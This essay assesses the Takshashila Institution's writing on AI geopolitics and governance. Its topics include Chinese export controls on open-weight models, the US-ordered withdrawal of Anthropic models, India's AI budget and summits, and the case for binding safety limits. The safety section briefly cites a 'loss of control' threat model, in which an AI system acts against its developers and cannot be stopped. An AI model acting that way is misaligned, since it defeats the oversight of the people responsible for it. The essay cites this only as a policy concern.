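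The advice on defence is good, but a government can patch its software and restrict chips at the same time. Companies had time to prepare because a developer willing to wait had reached this capability first. Kotasthane writes that other developers will soon catch up, and points to a similar product from Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company. If so, no country can keep such a capability to itself for long, and this is a fair point against the nuclear comparison. Yet even a lead of a few months would be valuable if defenders used it to fix the most serious flaws. The general-purpose view and the weapons view are also less opposed than he suggests, because a widely useful technology can have a few dangerous uses that governments try to control separately.

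The same edition commented on China's veto of Meta's plan to buy Manus, a company that makes AI agents. Kotasthane thought the choice of agency was significant. China's competition regulator has often stopped foreign takeovers for security reasons while citing harm to competition. This time the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's economic planning body, did so openly. It had also barred two of Manus's founders from travelling abroad since March. He inferred that Beijing now treats AI companies as national assets whose sale is a matter for planners.

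The NDRC has housed China's office for security reviews of foreign investment since 2021, so its involvement is good evidence that the grounds were security. It is weaker evidence that the NDRC is a new gatekeeper for all technology mergers, a claim Kotasthane made only conditionally. Beijing's later moves on AI exports fit his reading.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Business Today's *India's AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) described the order as extending American controls from chips to models, and as a warning about India's dependence on foreign technology.

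Kotasthane had anticipated the problem in the April paper, arguing that India should not have to rely on the "policy mood" in Washington and that joining Pax Silica, a US-led group for securing technology supply chains, would not guarantee access. India had been a member since February, but its access was still interrupted. Kotasthane had recommended using membership to negotiate predictable access to models as well as chips, and Indian officials sought much the same thing after the order. "We can't have abrupt cut-offs," said S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the electronics ministry, in *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026). Seth (2026) reported in *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands* that, according to New Delhi, Washington had promised that access would continue. At the end of June, however, Washington still wanted some restrictions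 on new models before wider release.

The episode is strong evidence that American access is unreliable, but it offers less guidance on how to respond. An Indian company that already used several models could have switched to another during those nineteen days, as Kotasthane recommends. However, if Chinese models are six to nine months behind, a company that needed the strongest system available had no full substitute. The order also provides no evidence about whether chip controls slow China.

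### China's export controls on AI

The programme's advice relies on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models. In *China Touts AI Clout, But Its Openness Won't Last*, posted on the institution's website on 23 July 2026, Kotasthane (2026) made what he called a falsifiable prediction that the Communist Party of China would impose export controls on China's frontier open-weight models before 1 January 2028. The controls might be licences, delayed releases, limits based on model size or restrictions on use. He argued that openness suited China while it was catching up, but that the Party had reasons to dislike it. For example, a downloaded model run outside Chinese servers will answer questions about Tiananmen Square that the domestic version blocks.

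Two weeks later he published a different date. The August paper with Pai and Reddy named three conditions for restrictions to make sense:

- The Chinese industry would have to shrink from hundreds of developers to between five and eight large ones, which Beijing could coordinate.
- Foreign developers would have to depend on Chinese cloud services so heavily that leaving was expensive.
- Developers elsewhere would have to be releasing enough good open-weight models to hold down American prices without China's help.

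Only the first was well under way, and the paper forecast that restrictions would begin in late 2028. Kotasthane repeated that date in his other newsletter, *Anticipating the Unintended*, in *#356 When Will China Block Its Open-weight Models?* The July prediction would be wrong if the August estimate was right.

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports, 14 of them to the prohibited part, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The ministries called the draft routine and said it was not aimed at any country. Twenty-three of the technologies concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) identifies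 the leading models as a target.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not accessing one through an API, which lets one program use another online. An Indian company could keep sending questions to a model in China, but it could run a new restricted model on a server in Bengaluru only if the developer had permission to release it.

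Companies must register before they export a listed technology. The draft would ban exports of large models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict exports of models of any size trained on "important data", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). It would also ban exports of AI for generating malicious code and restrict exports of tools for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Beijing evidently shares some of the American worry about models like Mythos.

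So far the new system has allowed model releases. Within a week, an account linked to China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. It added that most AI technology would remain free to export. Another developer, Z.ai, was offering the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for download at about the same time.

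Bharath Reddy and Arindam Goswami wrote about the order outside the newsletter, and their titles, listed on the Takshashila Institution's *Artificial Intelligence* page, summarize their positions. Reddy called the order "a switch, not a wall" in *The Indian Express*. Goswami told readers of the institution's blog to "ignore the list, watch the registration requirement", and titled an earlier post *You cannot embargo a download*. The approvals for DeepSeek and MiniMax fit this emphasis on registration. A government that approves every release today can refuse one later without a new law, although it can't recall copies already downloaded abroad.

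Kotasthane's July prediction, as worded, has very nearly come true. He had listed licensing among the possible forms of control, and requiring permission to release a frontier model is effectively licensing. The remaining doubt is over the word "impose". Companies were already registering in October, but the list of controlled technologies was still a draft when public comments closed on 15 November. If the ministries adopt it with leading open-weight models still covered, the prediction will have come true more than a year early. It was also fairly easy to satisfy, because it required only that controls exist, even if officials approved every application.

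The August paper predicted the form of Beijing's restrictions more accurately than their timing. It predicted that Beijing would license the strongest models for use abroad while keeping online access open, which is close to what the draft does. But Beijing acted about two years earlier than the paper predicted, when two of the paper's three conditions were, by its own account, unmet. Those conditions concerned when restrictions would benefit China commercially and diplomatically. The draft's rules on data and cyber tools suggest that security worries were enough for Beijing to act sooner.

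This weakens one part of Kotasthane's advice to India. In April he wrote that each Chinese open-weight release gave India a model it could use without depending on American goodwill or Chinese hardware. This is still true of the models already published. But India's access to future models will depend on Beijing's permission as well as a Chinese company's willingness to publish, and the most useful models are the most likely to need that permission.

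## AI governance in India and the place of safety

AI governance covers the laws, voluntary codes and public bodies that shape how people build and use AI. The programme has surveyed it twice. The Takshashila Institution published the first study, *State of AI Governance, 2024* (Reddy, Panicker and colleagues, 2025), in April 2025. The second, *State of AI Governance, 2025* (Goswami, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), concludes that "every major power chose innovation over accountability". Krishna discussed it in edition 151, in March 2026.

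Both studies score the United States, the European Union, China and India from 0 to 10 on five criteria: transparency and accountability, promotion of innovation, geopolitics, societal wellbeing, and the state's capacity to govern. Both describe the scoring as partly subjective. They give reasons for each country's scores but no rule for turning reasons into points, and the research team changed between the two years, so small changes in a score mean little. A high score doesn't always imply approval. On geopolitics, a country earns points for being able to deny AI technology to others, which Kotasthane thinks is bad for India.

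| | Study of April 2025 | Study of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Market-friendly rules, with chip controls to protect its lead | Most federal safety rules gone, states regulating instead |
| European Union | Comprehensive law centred on transparency and individual rights | Law taking effect, with proposals to simplify and delay it |
| China | Heavy state control for national security | State control plus a strong push for AI adoption and domestic chips |
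| India | Light regulation and public money for Indian models | Voluntary guidelines, more computing power, new oversight bodies |

The study's headline conclusion is too strong for its evidence. In the EU, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations must assess systemic risks and report serious incidents, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. China raised the penalties in its Cybersecurity Law and ordered companies to label AI-generated content. At least 27 US states passed more than 70 AI-related laws in 2025. Enforcement is patchy, and only three EU countries had appointed both kinds of authority that the AI Act requires. Elsewhere in the study, Goswami and colleagues say only that all four jurisdictions are leaning towards lighter regulation, which fits the facts better.

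The paper compares eight companies on their principles, risk mitigation, reporting, internal governance and openness to outside scrutiny. It gives no scores because the companies' practices differ too much. The comparison relies mostly on the companies' own policies, so it shows what they promise more than what they do. The eight include the consultancies Accenture and Deloitte but no Chinese or Indian developer, although, according to the paper, Chinese labs release most of the leading open-weight models.

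The two studies found much discussion at international gatherings but no binding agreements. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Both studies say so, but earlier passages in each wrongly name the EU instead of Britain.

### How the forecasts did

The first study ended with eleven forecasts for the following year. In the second, the authors judged six of them accurate, four partly accurate and one wrong. Two of the four forecasts they had made with high confidence were accurate, as were four of the seven they had made with moderate confidence. Eleven forecasts are too few to show whether the authors' confidence is a guide to accuracy.

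Some of the marking is generous. They gave themselves partial credit for predicting that limits based on training computation would stop mattering, because President Trump had revoked the Biden order containing the American limit. But he did that in January 2025, and the first study already mentions it. California then adopted the same limit in its law on frontier models (the most capable ones). They also gave partial credit to a forecast that American chip restrictions on China would not escalate, although Washington banned the H20 in the month the study appeared.

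Technopolitik was perhaps too harsh in marking as wrong its forecast that companies would underuse the computing power offered by the IndiaAI Mission. By early 2026 the Mission offered 38,000 GPUs and had allocated over ₹1,200 crore in subsidies to more than 300 users. That is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how heavily anyone used the chips.

The second study contains fifteen forecasts for 2026. One, made with high confidence, was that lawsuits between Washington and the states would end in light federal regulation. But in June the federal government made Anthropic withdraw two frontier models, a kind of control that none of the fifteen forecasts included. The forecast that Chinese labs would keep leading in open-weight models looks more likely to hold. Alibaba's Qwen models account for over 40% of new models adapted from existing ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations'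 *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

The paper also predicted that developers would keep building models for Indian languages but that few people would use them. The first prediction is holding up. Sarvam AI has trained a model with 105 billion parameters in Indian data centres, according to ThePrint. Testing the second prediction would require usage figures.

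### Why governments favour speed

In *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, Bharath Reddy (2026) tried to explain why governments struggle to change course even when the public wants restraint. He used a causal loop diagram, a chart of how each factor in a system raises or lowers the others. He started with "creative insecurity", a term from Mark Taylor's book *The Politics of Innovation* for how a military or economic threat from abroad can make political rivals at home agree to spend heavily on technology.

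Reddy thinks this insecurity drives two self-reinforcing loops. In the first, the Build Race, a worried government adopts an industrial policy, which attracts investment and makes the country's AI more capable. Other governments see this, feel less secure and do the same, which worries the first government again.

The second, the Sinking Floor, concerns international rules. Insecure governments won't accept binding commitments, so the agreements they reach are weak. Weak agreements make the whole system of rules less credible, so it doesn't reassure governments and they remain insecure.

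One loop, the Lagging Brake, pushes the other way. When AI does visible harm, the public demands oversight and governments regulate. But harms surface slowly, and lobbying grows with investment. Capable models also become cheap and common, so regulators face thousands of companies using them rather than a few developers building them.

A shocking event or better monitoring could strengthen the brake by letting governments respond sooner. Reddy's example of a shocking event is Mythos, which led governments to consider checking models before release.

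The diagram is a useful hypothesis, but Reddy doesn't measure the strength of any of its loops. His main evidence for the Sinking Floor is the series of AI summits from Bletchley in 2023 to Delhi in 2026, where he sees declarations growing broader and commitments weaker. China signed the Paris declaration, though Reddy says the two most capable states walked away there. Companies also made new safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, so the decline wasn't steady. Chatham House supports his broader point, arguing that competition between the United States and China has stalled talks on global AI governance.

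India fits the model only partly. Its government worries about security, but it also wants AI for farming, health and public services, and would probably favour light regulation even if it had no foreign rival.

### Voluntary rules and the Delhi summit

India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 follow that preference. They set out principles such as fairness and safety but leave most enforcement to existing laws and sector regulators, such as those for finance and health. They also establish an AI Governance Group and propose an AI Safety Institute to test systems and develop standards. Goswami and colleagues point out that the scheme relies on companies to comply voluntarily and has no dedicated enforcement budget. They note that India has no general law on AI risks but do not say that Parliament should pass one. The main compulsory rule they mention, on labelling synthetic content,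 deals with misleading information.

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where Prime Minister Narendra Modi presented principles for human-centred AI called MANAV, according to Digital Watch's *Weekly #250 AI governance moves South* (2026). Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes a shift in the agenda from safety to adoption and development. The United States, which had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, endorsed the non-binding Delhi Declaration. The advocacy group Global Partners Digital wrote in *The AI Governance Void* (2026) that it left uneasy, partly because the hosts seemed so close to the companies whose investment they wanted.

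Reddy sees the Delhi summit as the latest step in the decline of international rules. But the summit's focus shifted from safety to adoption, which is also the programme's main goal for India.

### What the writers want for India

The Takshashila Institution says its AI research favours competitive markets and open technologies, which it expects to build trust and widen access. Bharath Reddy (2024) warned in *Building the Yard* that India might miss AI's benefits if a few companies or countries kept control of the technology's building blocks. In September 2026, he and Rijesh Panicker published the paper *Why and How India Should Accelerate AI Diffusion*. Goswami wrote in the title of an October post that AI infrastructure "is not the same as AI diffusion". In both titles, "diffusion" means adoption and does not refer to the American chip rule.

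On AI sovereignty, the writers want India to secure only the parts of the supply chain where dependence is dangerous and to buy the rest from competing suppliers. Kotasthane, for example, advises using Chinese open-weight models, but not in defence or critical infrastructure.

This programme for India conflicts with Reddy's diagram over open technology. Open-weight models give Indian companies choice, but they also give thousands of people access to capable systems, which is one reason he gives for the brake failing. He doesn't say how a government should weigh the two. It might allow most open models and restrict only those with dangerous abilities, but it would then need a way to test for those abilities.

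Public spending shows the government's priorities more clearly. *#146 Budget Analysis* (Reddy and Krishna, 2026) examines the 2026–27 budget, and the Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* contains the same analysis with fuller figures.

| ₹ crore | Budget 2025–26 | Revised estimate 2025–26 | Budget 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | 2,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Research, Development and Innovation fund | 20,000 | 3,000 | 20,000 |
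| National Research Foundation | 2,000 | 1,948 | 2,000 |

The cabinet approved about ₹10,372 crore for the IndiaAI Mission over five years, but the mission spent only ₹19 crore in 2024–25. Even if it spends all of this year's budget, it will have used less than a fifth of the total in three years.

Reddy and Krishna see the government's approach as focused on AI adoption for ordinary people. All eleven mentions of AI in the budget speech concerned uses in areas such as farming, education and accessibility. But over 85% of the Mission's computing subsidies, more than ₹1,100 crore, went to developers of Indian generative models, including Sarvam and BharatGen. The Mission's five-year plan allocates 44% of the budget to computing, 19% to a centre for developing Indian models, under 7% to applications and about 2% to datasets.

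Reddy and Krishna call the ₹1,100 crore "disbursed", which can't be right if the budget figures are correct. The Mission's total spending up to March 2026 was only about ₹819 crore on the revised estimate. The ₹1,100 crore is probably the amount officials had awarded.

The two research schemes cover much more than AI. The innovation fund has ₹1 lakh crore (₹1 trillion) over six years. Fund managers will lend this money cheaply to private companies or invest it as equity in start-ups. The National Research Foundation gives grants. Reddy and Krishna think these schemes tackle a more basic problem, the weakness of Indian research. The fund has been slow to start, as the cut from ₹20,000 crore to ₹3,000 crore shows.

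AI adoption is growing fast but unevenly. Ten cities with less than a tenth of India's population have about half of its ChatGPT users, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. A government chatbot for farmers works in 11 languages but handles only about 8,000 queries a day, according to a parliamentary committee's report cited by Shobhankita Reddy in *#155 A sneak peak into the Indian Government's thinking on AI*. More GPUs won't do much to even out adoption or increase the chatbot's use.

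### The case for building

In *Build, Not Buy*, an article for Carnegie India, Konark Bhandari (2026) thinks a strategy of adoption rests on the unexamined assumption that foreign chips and models will stay available. He doubts this for two reasons. First, the AI Diffusion Framework could return, and the US Government Accountability Office has decided that the framework's repeal can't formally take effect until the administration submits it to Congress. Second, none of the roughly forty organisations to which Anthropic first released Mythos was Indian. Soon afterwards, Washington's June order cut off foreigners' access to another Anthropic model.

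Bhandari also doubts that cheap public access to imported GPUs solves much. He compares it to subsidising buses on an expensive toll road, because the hardware must still be bought at world market prices. He wants India to make something other AI powers need. His model is ASML, the Dutch company that worked for years with partners on a chipmaking technology others had given up on, and is now its only supplier. For India he suggests advanced packaging, especially interposers, the parts that connect chips inside a package. India could make them with 65 nm technology, and most American export controls apply to other parts of the supply chain.

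Bhandari's argument is closer to the programme's view than the title suggests. Takshashila's writers also want India to hold strategic positions in the chip industry, and Kotasthane praised the higher subsidy for advanced packaging. They disagree mainly about AI, where the programme relies more on having several suppliers and Bhandari on making India indispensable to suppliers. His approach would take many years to work, and selling interposers wouldn't guarantee access to a model like Mythos. Switching suppliers is faster, if another has a good enough model.

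Others reject the choice between autonomy and adapting foreign models. ISAS, a research institute in Singapore, explores a layered middle path between the two (2026). A guest on a Carnegie Endowment podcast argued that India needs both frontier research and adoption.

Bhandari's article also complicates Reddy's hope that a shocking event will strengthen restraint, because Bhandari looked at Mythos and concluded that India should build more. If governments react the same way, such an event will both strengthen restraint and speed up the Build Race.

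### The case for binding limits

People who want binding limits on AI begin with how severe the harm could be. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* says frontier models might help terrorists or hostile states obtain biological or nuclear weapons, or carry out devastating cyberattacks. It calls wise regulation a "national security imperative" and discusses a comprehensive regime of government oversight. They also worry about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can't stop it. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* describes unofficial expert dialogues that called for coordinated global action against both misuse and loss of control.

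On this view, voluntary rules fail where they matter most. A developer that slows down to test a model may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a court cannot undo an epidemic by awarding damages. Governments must therefore act before a model is released, and India's method of applying existing laws after harm occurs would be too late.

Technopolitik engages with only part of this argument. In edition 157 Kotasthane took the cyber risk from Mythos seriously, but he proposed better defence as the remedy. In edition 155 Shobhankita Reddy reported the parliamentary committee's concerns about deepfakes, fraud, privacy, lost jobs and the difficulty of verifying military AI. These harms are real, but most come from how people use AI. The scoring in the two governance studies has the same emphasis. Neither has a separate criterion for the safety of frontier models, and "societal wellbeing" covers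 harm from adopting AI in different sectors.

The programme's most direct criticism of safety arguments appeared outside the newsletter, in the Takshashila Institution's blog post *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026). The post discusses Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. The post argues that AI companies brought this on themselves by comparing AI to nuclear weapons, because if the comparison is right, an elected government has a better claim than a company to control the technology. It also calls the comparison as much an attempt at "regulatory capture" as a safety argument, since strict rules would keep out competitors.

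The point about elected governments is good. The charge of regulatory capture is weaker, since the post's only evidence of the companies' motives is that they would benefit, and their argument could still be correct even if it benefits them. Testing is needed to find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and the post doesn't discuss any tests.

It also leaves out the legislature by treating the dispute as a contest between a company and the executive. The Council on Foreign Relations asks where Congress was while officials set the terms for military AI. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen (2026) likewise blames a lack of governance. A law could bind both developers and the military, which is closer to what supporters of binding limits want than control by either side.

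The post predicted that Anthropic would probably settle and let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. It may also overstate how much the nuclear comparison explains the dispute. A military could object to any supplier that restricts how it uses a product, including software that nobody compares to nuclear weapons.

In September 2026, Bharath Reddy published an article in *The Indian Express* titled "US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems". He may well be right, but that doesn't settle whether they should. India wouldn't have to wait for them. It could require safety tests before companies offer the most capable models to Indian users, as the EU does to some extent, although India would risk losing early access to some models.

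The programme could justify such testing by its own priorities. Bhandari says Britain's AI safety institute was the only organisation outside the United States among the first to receive Mythos. He suggests that India might also have gained early access if it had had institutions able to evaluate frontier models.
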